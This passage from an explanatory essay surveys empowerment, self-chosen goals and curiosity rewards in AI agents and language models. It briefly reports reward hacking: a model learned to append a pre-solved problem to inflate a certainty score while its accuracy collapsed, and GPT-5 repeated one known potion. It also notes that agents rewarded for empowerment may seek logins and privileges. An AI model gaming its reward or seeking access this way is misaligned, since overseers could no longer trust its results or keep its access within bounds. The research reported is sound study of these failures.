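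Song and colleagues also estimated the empowerment of individual actions. They changed one website so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in. GPT-4o with a short memory succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. The estimate can be negative, although true empowerment cannot. Passwords accounted for most of the reliable difference, which makes sense because a correct username is useless without the password.

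The program had no prior information that logging in was important. Song and colleagues propose using the measure to detect when an agent gains access or privileges, which also suggests why an agent rewarded for empowerment might be dangerous.

### Who decides what counts as control?

Empowerment doesn't specify a task, and Klyubin and colleagues offered it as a measure for any agent in any world. But people chose the formula, and they still have to choose the actions, horizon and sensors used to calculate it. These choices can come close to setting a task. Salge and colleagues counted only positions, so their agents made places easier to reach. Ji and colleagues trained a simulated ant in an arena with a ball, and in one version they measured empowerment only over the ball's position. This rewarded the ant only for control over the ball, though not for kicking it anywhere in particular.

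The formula measures how many options an agent has and how reliable they are, but not how much they are worth. Song and colleagues point out that one good job offer can be more useful than several poor ones. People usually want money or freedom partly because it helps them get other things they want. An agent rewarded only for empowerment gathers options but has no further goal to use them for.

Such an agent can change its reward by changing the world, as the climbing agent did when it built a staircase, but it cannot change the reward formula or decide that something other than its position should count. Salge and colleagues describe experiments in which an evolutionary search chose where to place an agent's sensors to increase its empowerment. The designer would otherwise have chosen the placement, and the agent had no part in the choice either way.

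## Agents that set their own goals

An agent with a goal tries to achieve a particular result, such as getting a ball to the far wall, and it can fail. The simulated ant had no such goal, since it was rewarded for control over the ball. Some agents choose their own goals and practise achieving them.

### The parts of a goal-setting agent

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that appeared in its final form in 2022, define a goal as a compact description of a result plus a function that measures progress towards it. They call agents that generate and pursue their own goals autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "end". Such an agent needs four parts. In the corridor of a thousand squares they might be:

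- A space of possible goals: "stand on square n", where n is any number from 1 to 1,000.
- A rule for choosing among them: pick n at random, for example, or favour squares the robot is getting better at reaching.
- A test for success: 1 if the robot reaches square n in time, and 0 if it doesn't.
- A policy that depends on the goal as well as the state: on square 300, the robot steps right if its goal is 400 and left if its goal is 200.

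The robot picks a goal, tries to reach it, scores the attempt, adjusts its policy and picks again. The test for success is a reward function, so picking a goal means picking a reward function. The robot with the novelty bonus could not do this because its reward formula never changed. But the robot that picks goals still chooses only the number in "stand on square n", a template written by a designer.

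The program can also learn from failed attempts. If the robot aims for square 400 but stops at 390, the program can relabel the attempt as a success at reaching 390 and train on it. This technique is called hindsight learning.

### The robot with two joysticks

Oudeyer's group developed this approach on robots. *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (2013) describes an early design with two levels. The upper level chooses a goal, and the lower level tries actions that might achieve it.

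In *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017) gave a robot a harder set of things to discover. The robot, a humanoid torso with one working arm, stood in front of two joysticks. The right joystick steered a second robot, which could hit a tennis ball. The ball's speed controlled some lights, and the ball set off a sound when it touched the edge of its arena.

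The engineers supplied 15 goal spaces, one for each object. A goal was a path for that object to follow over five seconds. The robot could affect seven of the objects, counting its own hand, the lights and the sound. Of the other eight, two moved at random and six never moved. The robot started with no information about which objects it could affect. Each attempt went roughly like this:

1. The robot chose an object, usually favouring those with the most learning progress but choosing at random 20% of the time.
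2. It picked a random goal for that object.
3. It recalled the earlier movement whose result had come closest to this goal, and usually varied it slightly.
4. It measured how far the new result was from the goal, and compared this with the result of its most similar earlier attempt. Any fall in the distance counted as progress.
5. It stored the result for use with any later goal.

Forestier and colleagues compared several versions of the robot, each of which made 5,000 movements. A robot that moved at random explored many hand positions but little else. A robot that set goals only for the ball did no better, because it kept trying to move the ball before it could work a joystick. A third version followed a sequence that the engineers had planned, starting with the hand and ending with the sound. It did well in some runs, but in others it did not discover the next object in the time allowed.

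The robot guided by learning progress did much better and discovered the lights and the sound, but a robot that chose all its goals at random did about as well. Both benefited from side effects. When the robot with random goals set goals for the left joystick, it also moved the right one in about 5% of attempts, which almost never happened when it set goals for its hand. When it set goals for the right joystick, it moved the second robot about 15% of the time.

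Having many kinds of goals clearly helped. The experiment gives little evidence that the rule for choosing among them also helped, but Forestier and colleagues ran each goal-setting version only three times, so they could have missed a modest advantage.

### How much the agent supplies

An agent could also learn to describe goals, to recognise which descriptions make valid goals and to judge its own success. Colas and colleagues call any agent that chooses its own goals autotelic, but most of the systems they survey rely on people for at least some of these other tasks.

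This definition is broad. Colas and colleagues point out that even Agent57 meets it if its selector counts as part of the agent, because choosing how much weight to give novelty amounts to choosing a reward function. Whether Agent57 is autotelic therefore depends on where someone draws the agent's boundary.

Some agents generate their own goals. One method trains an image generator on what the agent has seen and uses the generated pictures as goals, which limits the agent to variations on its past experience. An algorithm called IMAGINE avoids this limit by recombining the words of goals it already knows into new ones, some of which describe things the agent has never seen.

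Researchers have also tried several rules for choosing goals. Choosing goals of medium difficulty sounds sensible, but like a reward for prediction error, it can trap an agent on things that depend on chance. Learning progress avoids this, and one version multiplies it by the failure rate:

value = (1 − success rate) × learning progress

If an agent is improving at a rate of 0.1 on each of two goals, the one with a 20% success rate is worth 0.08 and the one with a 90% success rate is worth 0.01. The agent therefore spends more time on what it still does badly.

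### Tasks generated by the environment: POET and XLand

In other systems, a program outside the agent keeps producing new tasks. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and Clune (2019) paired obstacle courses with simulated two-legged walkers. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) explains that once a walker scores above a threshold, its course becomes eligible for copying, and the program makes randomly altered copies of some eligible courses. The program also tests every walker on every course, and replaces a course's walker if another does better there.

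DeepMind's XLand applied the idea on a much larger scale. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes a generator of three-dimensional worlds containing ramps, coloured objects and up to three players. It also generated goals by combining simple relations such as "near", "on", "seeing" and "holding". A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or else to be near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding it. The agent received its goal along with its view of the world, and earned 1 point for every moment the goal was satisfied.

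The program also selected the agent's training tasks. According to Colas and colleagues, it chose tasks on which a comparison policy did badly and the agent was likely to beat that policy but unlikely to score highly. This removed tasks that were too easy or hopeless, and the selection changed as the agent improved.

After training on 700,000 different games, the agent earned at least some reward in every test task that a human could solve. It did well at Capture the Flag, which it had never played. On unfamiliar tasks, it sometimes tried things out until it reached a state that satisfied the goal.

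The XLand agent did not choose its goals. Engineers wrote the list of relations and the conditions for a useful task, and the program generated and filtered candidate tasks. The agent affected the selection only through its results.

### Voyager: a language model proposes the tasks

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, had GPT-4 propose tasks for a character in Minecraft, a game of mining and building that has no set ending. They did not retrain the model or give it a numerical reward. Voyager worked entirely through prompts:

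1. GPT-4 received an overall aim, to "discover as many diverse things as possible". It also received the character's possessions, surroundings and health, and lists of the tasks it had completed and failed. It then proposed the next task.
2. GPT-4 wrote a program to carry out the task. If the program failed, GPT-4 revised it using the game's messages and any errors, for up to four rounds.
3. A second instance of GPT-4 judged whether the character had completed the task and, if not, suggested what to change.
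4. If the task succeeded, the program went into a skill library with a description. For each later task, Voyager retrieved the five most relevant programs, which GPT-4 could use as building blocks.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as its rivals. It made iron tools after 21 rounds on average, compared with 135 for AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent also built on GPT-4. It made a diamond tool in one run out of three, which no rival managed. The rivals were at some disadvantage because they were designed for text tasks and Wang and colleagues had to adapt them to Minecraft.

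When the researchers replaced GPT-4's proposals with a random sequence of tasks, Voyager found 93% fewer items. Without the second GPT-4 to judge success, it found 73% fewer. Its skills also transferred to a new world, where it started with no possessions and completed four unfamiliar tasks in every run, including making a compass.

GPT-4 sometimes proposed making a copper sword, which does not exist in Minecraft. The judge sometimes failed to recognise that a piece of spider string meant the character had killed a spider.

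Wang and colleagues describe Voyager's exploration as driven by curiosity, though it may not meet later criteria for curiosity. GPT-4 chose every task to serve an aim that people had written. *VoyagerVision* (2025) describes the task-proposing prompt as focused on collecting resources, from wood up to diamond. If someone had changed the aim to collecting as much gold as possible, GPT-4 would have chosen a different series of tasks.

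### What makes a goal interesting?

An agent can easily find goals that it could learn but that are not worth learning. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware in slightly new ways. Rewarding learning progress does not rule this out, because each arrangement may offer something to learn. *OMNI* argues that every simple formula for interestingness has a similar loophole. It instead uses a language model to identify interesting goals, since the model has learned from human writing, which often describes what people find interesting or boring.

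They tested this in Crafter, with the survival part of the game removed. They treated 15 tasks as interesting and added 1,023 extremely hard tasks and 90 boring variations, such as collecting a set number of pieces of wood. A program gave each task a weight based on learning progress. They then gave GPT-3 a list of what the agent already did well, told it the aim was to learn "as many interestingly different skills as possible", and had it predict which other tasks were interesting. The program multiplied the weights of the tasks GPT-3 judged boring by 0.001.

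Suppose the agent is making equal progress on each of the 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones, and none on the hard ones. If it chooses tasks by learning progress alone, it spends 90/105 of its practice, or 86%, on boring tasks. If the language model sorts every task correctly, that share falls to 0.09/15.09, or 0.6%.

OMNI did better than learning progress alone in Crafter and two other simulated worlds. In Crafter, however, the researchers had decided beforehand which tasks were interesting, so the result shows that GPT-3's judgements were useful for learning skills those researchers valued. A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has a language model write new tasks as code. A second check then compares each task with the most similar earlier ones to judge whether it is interestingly different.

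*MAGELLAN* (2025) returns to learning progress but makes it practical for very large sets of goals. Earlier methods had to track goals one by one or rely on experts to group them. In MAGELLAN, a language-model agent predicts its own progress from the meaning of each goal. For example, if it is getting better at growing carrots, it can predict, before trying, that it will improve at growing potatoes. Using these predictions, the agent learned to achieve every goal in a large set.

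An agent using MAGELLAN might also avoid some boring repetition. Once it can collect three pieces of wood, it could predict that it has little to learn from collecting four. But it has no way to tell whether a new, learnable skill is worth having.

### Do language models choose goals as people do?

Systems like OMNI use a language model instead of human judgement to decide what to pursue. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares the goals that people and models choose when free to pick their own.

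In the task, a player tries to brew six potions. Each has a hidden recipe of two or four ingredients in a fixed order, and some recipes contain clues to others. After 12 practice attempts, the player makes 144 more, choosing which potion to try each time and learning whether the recipe was right. A surprise test then covers all six potions and two new ones. The researchers had data from 175 people, who received no extra reward for learning recipes. They also ran five models 50 times each on a text version. One of the models, Centaur, had been trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate people.

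The table gives averages. Variety measures how evenly a player spread its choices, from 0 for always choosing the same potion to 1.79 for choosing all six equally often.

| Player | Correct while learning | Correct in test on the six potions | Chose the same potion as last time | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.12 |
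| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 1.41 |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe and kept making that potion. Its median test score was 17%, or one potion in six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly stuck with the first potion on the list, usually without finding its recipe. People tried different potions, gradually learned their recipes and often repeated them in a regular cycle. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to this pattern, but its runs varied less than people's did.

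When GPT-5 was asked to reason step by step, its success rate while learning rose to 99%, but it still chose the same potion as last time in 98% of attempts. Telling models to act like the human participants made little difference. GPT-5.4, which used the same kind of web page as the participants, also tended to repeat itself, even when its recipe was wrong.

Molinaro and colleagues describe the behaviour of GPT-5 and Qwen3 as a sign of "reward hacking", meaning that the models exploited a known solution to keep getting positive feedback. A more charitable reading is that GPT-5 played the game as described. The prompt was about creating potions and did not mention a test, and GPT-5 created many potions. People had no warning of the test either, but they treated the game as a chance to learn.

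The study shows that a model may not look for variety if it isn't told to. OMNI tells its model to look for interestingly different skills, so the study does not show that OMNI's judgements are wrong. The models tested are also no longer current, and the researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning effort in the main experiment.

A newer model behaved very differently in a richer setting. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours each. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Every hour, the researchers reset the island and cleared the model's working context, but each agent kept its own notes. They gave the agents no task, though a file described each agent as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring.

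The agents built towers, drew patterns with the cubes and tested how far they could throw things. One set up the cubes as bowling pins and rolled the rock at them. Another challenged itself to hop around a ring of eight cubes without touching the ground. A third never reached a raised platform and spent most of its time making pictures, including a butterfly and a sailboat.

The researchers then gave the agents four tasks, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time. The experienced agents generally did better than new ones. Deleting an agent's notes on a technique made it worse at the task that needed that technique, so the agents had learned something useful from pursuing their own goals. The results could differ from those in the potion game because of the newer model, the richer world or the description of the agent as curious.

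### Goals, rules and standards

An artificial agent might choose its goal, its rule for choosing goals, or the standard by which it judges that rule, and it might make any of these choices without making the others. A reader, for example, chooses a goal when she chooses her next novel. If she always picks from the prize lists, that is her rule for choosing. If she drops the lists after a dull year because she has decided she would rather be surprised than well informed, she has changed the standard by which she judges the rule.

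| System | What chose each goal? | Where did the rule for choosing come from? | What standard did people use to judge the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick robot | The robot, partly at random | Engineers | Range of results produced |
| XLand | A task-generating program | Engineers | Scores on new tasks |
| Voyager | GPT-4 | GPT-4's training and an aim that people wrote | Items found and skills learned |
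| OMNI | A program outside the agent | Engineers and a language model's judgements | Success at varied tasks |
| MAGELLAN | The agent | Engineers | Goals mastered |
| Models in the potion game | The model | The model's training and the prompt | Similarity to people |
| Island agents | The model | The model's training and a file that people wrote | Signs of play and later skills |

The joystick robot, Voyager, MAGELLAN, the potion-game models and the island agents all chose goals, but none clearly chose its own rule for selecting them. The joystick robot and MAGELLAN updated their estimates of learning progress but could not stop using learning progress as their rule. Voyager and the island agents had more freedom because they had no fixed formula to follow, but GPT-4 did not compare different ways of choosing tasks and settle on one.

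People set the standard in every case. Colas and colleagues want autotelic agents to produce more and more behaviour that people find interesting, and they conclude that people will have to judge it, partly by subjective standards.

The joystick robot's program gives it no way to choose its own standard, for example by deciding that mastering one trick matters more than variety and then changing how it picks goals. An island agent has more scope, since it could write in its notes that drawing patterns had become pointless and act on that an hour later.

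## Language models described as curious

The island agents were language models with a file that described them as curious. Other researchers have tried to train curiosity into language models, using rewards adapted from the bonuses for game-playing agents. Some of these rewards improved the models' results in mathematics. In November 2026, a group including Schmidhuber argued that such models still do not investigate anything, and set out five requirements for a curious agent.

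### Rewarding surprising answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program samples one from those probabilities. To train a model in mathematics by reinforcement learning, developers have it write several answers to each problem. A program checks the final results, and training makes the token choices that led to correct answers more likely. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward usually comes only at the end.

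During reinforcement learning, language models often settle early on one way of answering and stop trying others. Several teams have therefore adopted exploration bonuses from game-playing agents. Yang and colleagues list methods based on prediction error, visit counts and uncertainty, and note that nobody has compared them on a shared benchmark.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried counting. They reduced each answer to a short code and counted how often each code came up, but most answers got the same code or a neighbouring one, so the counts could not tell one line of reasoning from another. Their own method, Curiosity-Driven Exploration, uses two signals from inside the system instead. The first measures how improbable the model found its own answer:

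B = −(1/T) · (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and p₁ to p_T are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. If it gave each token a probability of 0.9, B is 0.11. If it gave each token 0.5, B is 0.69. Researchers usually report this as perplexity, which is e raised to the power B.

A model that earned reward for improbable text alone could collect it by writing nonsense, so Dai and colleagues cap the bonus:

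new reward = r + ω · min(|r|/κ, α·B)

where r is the reward for correctness, κ sets the cap, α scales the bonus and ω is a weight that shrinks during training. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with κ at 2 and the other two settings at 1. A correct answer then earns 1.11 if the model found it familiar and 1.5 if it found it surprising. A wrong answer earns −0.89 if it was familiar and −0.5 if it was surprising. Confident mistakes cost the most, and a wrong answer can never earn more than a right one.

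The second signal needs a critic, a network that estimates from a partly written answer how much reward the finished answer will get. Dai and colleagues gave the critic several output heads, trained each on a different random sample of answers, and used the spread of their estimates as the bonus. The spread shrank as training went on, and it was wider for unfamiliar questions than for those in the training set. The team proved that, in a simplified setting, this spread matches a standard bonus for rarely visited states.

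In separate tests of the two bonuses on Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, the perplexity bonus raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 48.2% to 50.6%. The critic disagreement bonus, with 16 heads, raised it from 46.5% to 48.6% under a different training algorithm. On one set of competition problems, the perplexity bonus raised the share that the model solved at least once in 16 tries from 41.9% to 48.5%.

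These gains are modest, and they depended on switching the bonus off. When Dai and colleagues kept its weight constant, average accuracy was 48.2%, the same as with no bonus. The best schedule kept the weight high early on and then cut it abruptly. The bonus also had the useful side effect of keeping the model more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. In ordinary training, that difference was present at the start but gradually disappeared.

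### Rewarding confidence

Intuitor, a method from the same year, rewards nearly the opposite. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, started from the observation that language models tend to be less confident when they are wrong. They dropped the check on the final answer and rewarded the model only for its own certainty, which for a single token is

certainty = −(1/V) · Σ log(V · p_j)

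where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, p_j is the probability of token j, and the sum covers them all. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an even split scores 0, a 90–10 split scores 0.51 and a 99–1 split scores 1.61. The reward is the average over the whole answer.

The team trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems without giving it any solutions:

| Training reward | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH500 (competition maths) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
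|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Own certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

Rewarding the model for certainty worked almost as well as rewarding it for correct answers in mathematics, and much better in programming, which the model had not practised. Zhao and colleagues think that rewarding certainty across the whole answer encourages the model to spell out its reasoning until its certainty about the result is high. In the programming tests, the trained models often reasoned in words before writing code.

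The model could also raise its score without giving better answers. In one version, a frozen copy of the original model scored the answers. After about 100 updates, the model in training learned to append a second problem, already solved, to its answer. The frozen copy gave that part a very high certainty score, so the overall score rose while accuracy collapsed. Zhao and colleagues did not see this when the scoring model changed along with the model in training.

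### Why the gains give way to collapse

Updating the scorer did not stop the method from failing in longer runs. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with Intuitor's reward, and all three improved at first and then got worse. In two of them, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy on test problems fell to zero while their certainty kept rising.

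He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why this should happen. Their simplest case is a model that earns reward for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. If the majority answer has a share p, one full round of training would raise it to

new share = k·p / (k·p + 1 − p)

where k is larger than 1 and depends on how far training may move the model. If 60% of the answers agree and k is 3, the share rises to 82% after one round and 93% after two. In practice each update covers only part of that distance, but the direction is the same. The formula contains nothing about whether the majority is right. The team calls this process sharpening, and shows that rewards for certainty work in a similar way.

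Their experiments fit the theory. They trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a certainty reward. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only increased the model's confidence in the answer it already preferred. On larger sets of problems, all five rewards they tried improved performance at first and then worsened it, and training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps under the most stable settings they could find. One reward drove the model towards very short answers, because it multiplied probabilities, which gives longer answers lower scores. Two others drove it towards repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

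He and colleagues found that the same rewards could help on small sets of problems without causing collapse. Lu and colleagues also improved on certainty rewards with a method that ranks the tokens in each answer from most to least certain. It rewards an answer only if, at enough points along the ranking, it is more certain than at least three quarters of the other answers. On Qwen3-1.7B, average accuracy across 12 benchmarks was 45.3% at the end of training, compared with 43.5% for Intuitor at its peak and 39.2% before training. These approaches delay or reduce the decline, but the reward still comes only from the model's own probabilities.

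### Problems the model writes for itself

A model can also practise on problems of its own. In R-Zero, one model earns reward for writing problems that leave another about 50% confident. The second model learns from majority votes, so it is susceptible to the same sharpening. Absolute Zero (2025), which needs no problems or solutions from people, avoids this by having the model work on programming problems that a computer can check. According to He and colleagues, it runs code to produce correct reference solutions, and its only reward comes from tests of the results.

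He and colleagues count a reward from running code as external, since a program's output does not depend on how confident the model is. They expect such methods to scale further than rewards for certainty, because a test is as reliable for a strong model as for a weak one. The model can also learn something new from running code, which it cannot do by consulting its own confidence. In this respect Absolute Zero is closer than Intuitor to the early curious machines, although its reward measures success at a problem rather than what the model has learned about its surroundings.

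### Five requirements for a curious agent

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, 2026) argues that present agents explore "stochastically", by drawing varied samples, and not curiously. It points out that after training, a language model is a fixed function that takes in a text and gives probabilities for the next token. Developers can make its output more varied by sampling more randomly, generating many answers and picking the best, searching through branching lines of reasoning, or adding documents to the text. An agent can also act and read the results, but none of this changes the function.

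The paper illustrates the difference with an agent that studies a new material. A sampling agent generates many hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and adds the failures to its notes. A curious agent keeps several competing hypotheses, works out what each predicts for every possible experiment, and runs the experiment that would best tell them apart. It then revises its hypotheses and uses them to choose the next experiment.

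The table sets out their five requirements. The context window is the text a model can take in at one time.

| Requirement | What it rules out | Proposed test of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Predict how the environment responds to actions | Signals that measure only the model's own output | The agent forecasts the result of an action, and testers compare the forecast with what happens |
| Update the predictions from current interaction | Improvement that comes only from earlier training or a fixed library | After a set of observations, its errors on new cases fall more than those of an agent that did not get them |
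| Act to learn | Choosing every action for the sake of the task | Between actions about equally useful for the task, it prefers the more informative one, and stops doing so when testers remove the intrinsic signal |
| Retain the improvement | Knowledge that exists only in the context window | Its accuracy survives clearing the context, but not wiping its saved records too |
| Choose what to investigate | Working only on questions that people or the environment supply | None |

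An agent that meets the first four requirements is curious about a subject someone has given it. Only what the paper calls open-ended curiosity also requires the agent to choose what to investigate. The paper connects open-ended curiosity with an old division of scientific work into answering questions and coming up with good ones.

These requirements come from Schmidhuber's branch of curiosity research in reinforcement learning. The corridor robot's novelty bonus involves no predictions, and random network distillation predicts the output of a fixed network, not the result of an action. Neither method meets the first requirement, though researchers have long called both curious or intrinsically motivated. The requirements are therefore better read as a proposal for how to use the word "curious" than as a record of how people have used it.

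### Which systems meet them

Amayuelas and colleagues judge specific systems by their published designs. They conclude that Curiosity-Driven Exploration fails the first requirement because perplexity measures how unusual the model's own text is. They say CoVo, which rewards a model for consistent and varied reasoning, fails it too. Both methods may be useful for training, but neither gives the agent information about how the world responds to its actions.

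Voyager saves programs that worked, and the agent Reflexion saves comments on its failures. These records change what the agents do later, but neither agent has a component that scores predictions about the environment, so neither can choose an action because that action is likely to improve its predictions. A different objection applies to AlphaEvolve, which evolves programs to maximise a score, and The AI Scientist, which generates hypotheses and runs experiments. They choose their own subgoals, but people set the overall problem, so they don't fully choose what to investigate.

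WorldLLM is the paper's main example of a system that meets the first four requirements. It keeps a set of hypotheses, in ordinary language, about how its environment responds, and revises them when it sees the results of its actions. It chooses actions only for intrinsic reward. Rewarding prediction error worked best, while a version that rewarded learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate.

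Two more systems choose what to do next based on what they expect to learn. SENSEI trains a model of its world and seeks out situations where that model is uncertain, so what it learns is stored in the network. AutoDiscovery has a language model estimate how likely a hypothesis is to be true, both before and after an experiment on real data, and uses the size of the change to guide its search. It stores its results in a tree of hypotheses and does not update a model. None of the three systems fully chooses its own questions. AutoDiscovery comes closest because it works without a set research goal, but people supply its datasets.

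*Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent that predicts the next screen and compares it with the real one. When its total prediction error for an app passes a threshold, the agent looks the app up in manuals, source code and records of past use. With GPT-5, it completed 88.8% of tasks on a standard benchmark. The agent does predict its environment, but its errors lead it to read about the app rather than try the action that would teach it most.

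Amayuelas and colleagues say only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity in systems whose workings are hidden inside a network, and they offer the behavioural tests as a way to find out whether it is there. The island agents may already have come close to passing the test for retained improvement, since they got worse at using a technique when they lost their notes on it. But that experiment measured task success rather than the prediction accuracy that the proposed test measures.

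### Does learning within the context window count?

An agent's predictions can improve without any change to its network. If a command has failed three times and the failures are in the context window, a language model will usually predict that it will fail again. Researchers call this in-context learning, and some have shown that it can resemble Bayesian inference, in which evidence shifts belief among competing explanations. A critic can therefore say that present agents already make learning progress, and that their observations cause it.

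Amayuelas and colleagues accept much of this. They allow that in-context learning may meet the first two requirements, but say that it does not by itself meet the next two, because the agent still chooses actions to complete its task rather than to learn from them, and it loses what it has learned when the observations leave its context window. They similarly reply that reinforcement learning does change the network, but only between tasks, which is too late to affect what the agent investigates during a task.

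Granting the first two requirements weakens the paper's own slogan about sampling from a fixed distribution. Any learning program can be described as a fixed rule applied to everything it has recorded. The Playground robot's program never changed either, only its store of experiences and the predictors it built from them. The robot was different because it used its progress to decide what to do next, so the argument rests mostly on the requirement to act to learn.

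Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, tested whether in-context learning could drive such decisions. They used two networks:

1. The predictor practised on records of random actions in many versions of an environment, each with different hidden rules. It learned to forecast the next observation from the record so far. The team then froze it.
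2. The policy chose actions in new versions of the environment. Its reward depended only on the predictor's forecasts, and it received nothing for completing a task.

One of the rewards asks how much a single observation improves the forecasts of everything that follows. The program makes each later forecast twice, once with the full record and once with that observation masked, and adds up the differences:

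reward for sₜ = Σ [log ρ(later observation | full record) − log ρ(later observation | record without sₜ)]

where sₜ is the observation and ρ is the probability that the predictor gives. If masking an observation lowers the probability of one later result from 0.8 to 0.4, that result adds log 2 to the reward.

The ideal reward would be the information that an observation gives about the environment's hidden rules. Elmoznino and colleagues proved that no reward built from a finite number of forecasts equals this ideal in every environment. Suppose a robot already knows that each step it takes along an icy corridor fails half the time. Seeing which square it has reached still helps it forecast the next square, so the robot earns a reward even though it has no rules left to learn.

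The difficulty disappears if the result of an action depends on the action and the hidden rules but not on the current state. In the code-breaking game Mastermind, for example, a guess doesn't change the secret code, so it would get the same feedback at any point in the game. The expected reward then approaches the ideal, given a long enough record. The program can then also compute Schmidhuber's measure of learning progress, which requires predicting the same event again after learning from it, by asking for a second forecast of the same action's result.

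The experiments used three environments of this kind: a puzzle about how potions transform stones, a task of estimating an unknown surface from noisy measurements, and Mastermind. When the results included noise, policies rewarded for surprise did worse than random choice, while the masking reward and the learning-progress reward still led to informative actions. In Mastermind without noise, policies trained with any of the three rewards did well.

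These results support part of the critic's reply. A frozen network can measure learning progress through its context alone, and another network can learn to act on that measurement. But the team had to build and train the second network, and the gains are still lost when the context window ends. A separate predictor was also trained for each environment, and Elmoznino and colleagues warn that large language models are often poorly calibrated. Most work done by language-model agents, such as editing files or sending messages, changes the situation in which they next act. The proof implies that the rewards would be biased in such work, though not necessarily useless.

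### Finding the answer and ignoring it

If learning from context were enough to make agents curious, they should at least follow up surprising and useful information they come across. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by planting complete solutions where agents would find them. In Terminal-Bench (work at a computer's command line) and SWE-Bench (repairing software), the working folder contained a file called solution.sh. In AppWorld, where agents do everyday jobs such as managing email, an added command was described as returning the full solution. The table gives the results for the model gpt-oss-120b.

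| Benchmark | Attempts in which the agent saw the solution | Attempts in which it opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2% | 37.1% |
| SWE-Bench | 98.2% | 17.4% |
| AppWorld | 97.5% | 0.5% |

Other models showed the same gap. An agent might ignore a solution because it suspects a trap or thinks that using it would be cheating. To check, Engländer and colleagues had a second language model read what agents wrote in their reasoning after seeing a solution they didn't use. It found no cases of suspicion, and in at most 5% of cases the agent said it preferred its own approach. In the SWE-Bench attempts, the reasoning hardly ever mentioned the solution. Written reasoning may leave out something that affected the choice, but other results also suggest that suspicion was not the cause. Renaming the file to say that it contained the solution and should be read first made little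 difference. More reasoning, which would give an agent more chance to become suspicious, raised use of the solution on Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37%.

The agents could use the information when something drew their attention to it. Use rose from 37% to 53% when the agent was asked, just after it saw the file, whether anything it had observed might be relevant, and to 95% when it was told directly to run the file. Giving agents a special tool for editing files made them less likely to look at the solution, though it usually improved their work. Engländer and colleagues suggest that training teaches agents to look for expected information and not to notice anything else. Their three attempts to correct this with further training failed.

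This study measured whether agents followed up what they had seen, so it bears more directly on the requirement to act to learn than on prediction, although Amayuelas and colleagues cite it as evidence that agents with tools do not measurably improve their predictions. The models tested are no longer the strongest available, and newer ones may do better. The prompt that best got agents to investigate also gave the best results on the original Terminal-Bench, which had no planted solutions, raising success from 40.0% to 44.5%. Looking into unexpected things therefore seems to help with ordinary work too.

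### Curiosity and self-motivation

Meeting the five requirements shows that an agent is curious, but not that it is a person. The requirements do not include consciousness or self-awareness, and an agent could meet the first four while investigating only what its owner told it to. In the new material example, the curious agent chooses its own experiments, but someone else decided the material was worth studying.

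Choosing what to investigate comes closest to Warren's self-motivated activity, because the direction of the work no longer comes from outside. But an agent that comes up with its own questions may not have come up with its reason for asking them. Schmidhuber's PowerPlay, cited as a forerunner, invents its own problems because Schmidhuber designed it to seek progress in compressing what it observes.

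## The argument that the agent still pursues its designer's objective

A critic can argue that every curious machine, like PowerPlay, chooses its actions, and sometimes its goals, to satisfy a rule that someone else wrote. Chandra Sripada, who works in philosophy and psychiatry at the University of Michigan, developed an argument of this kind in a May 2026 talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, at *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium* at UMass Amherst. He asked whether a reinforcement learning agent can ever deserve praise, blame or punishment.

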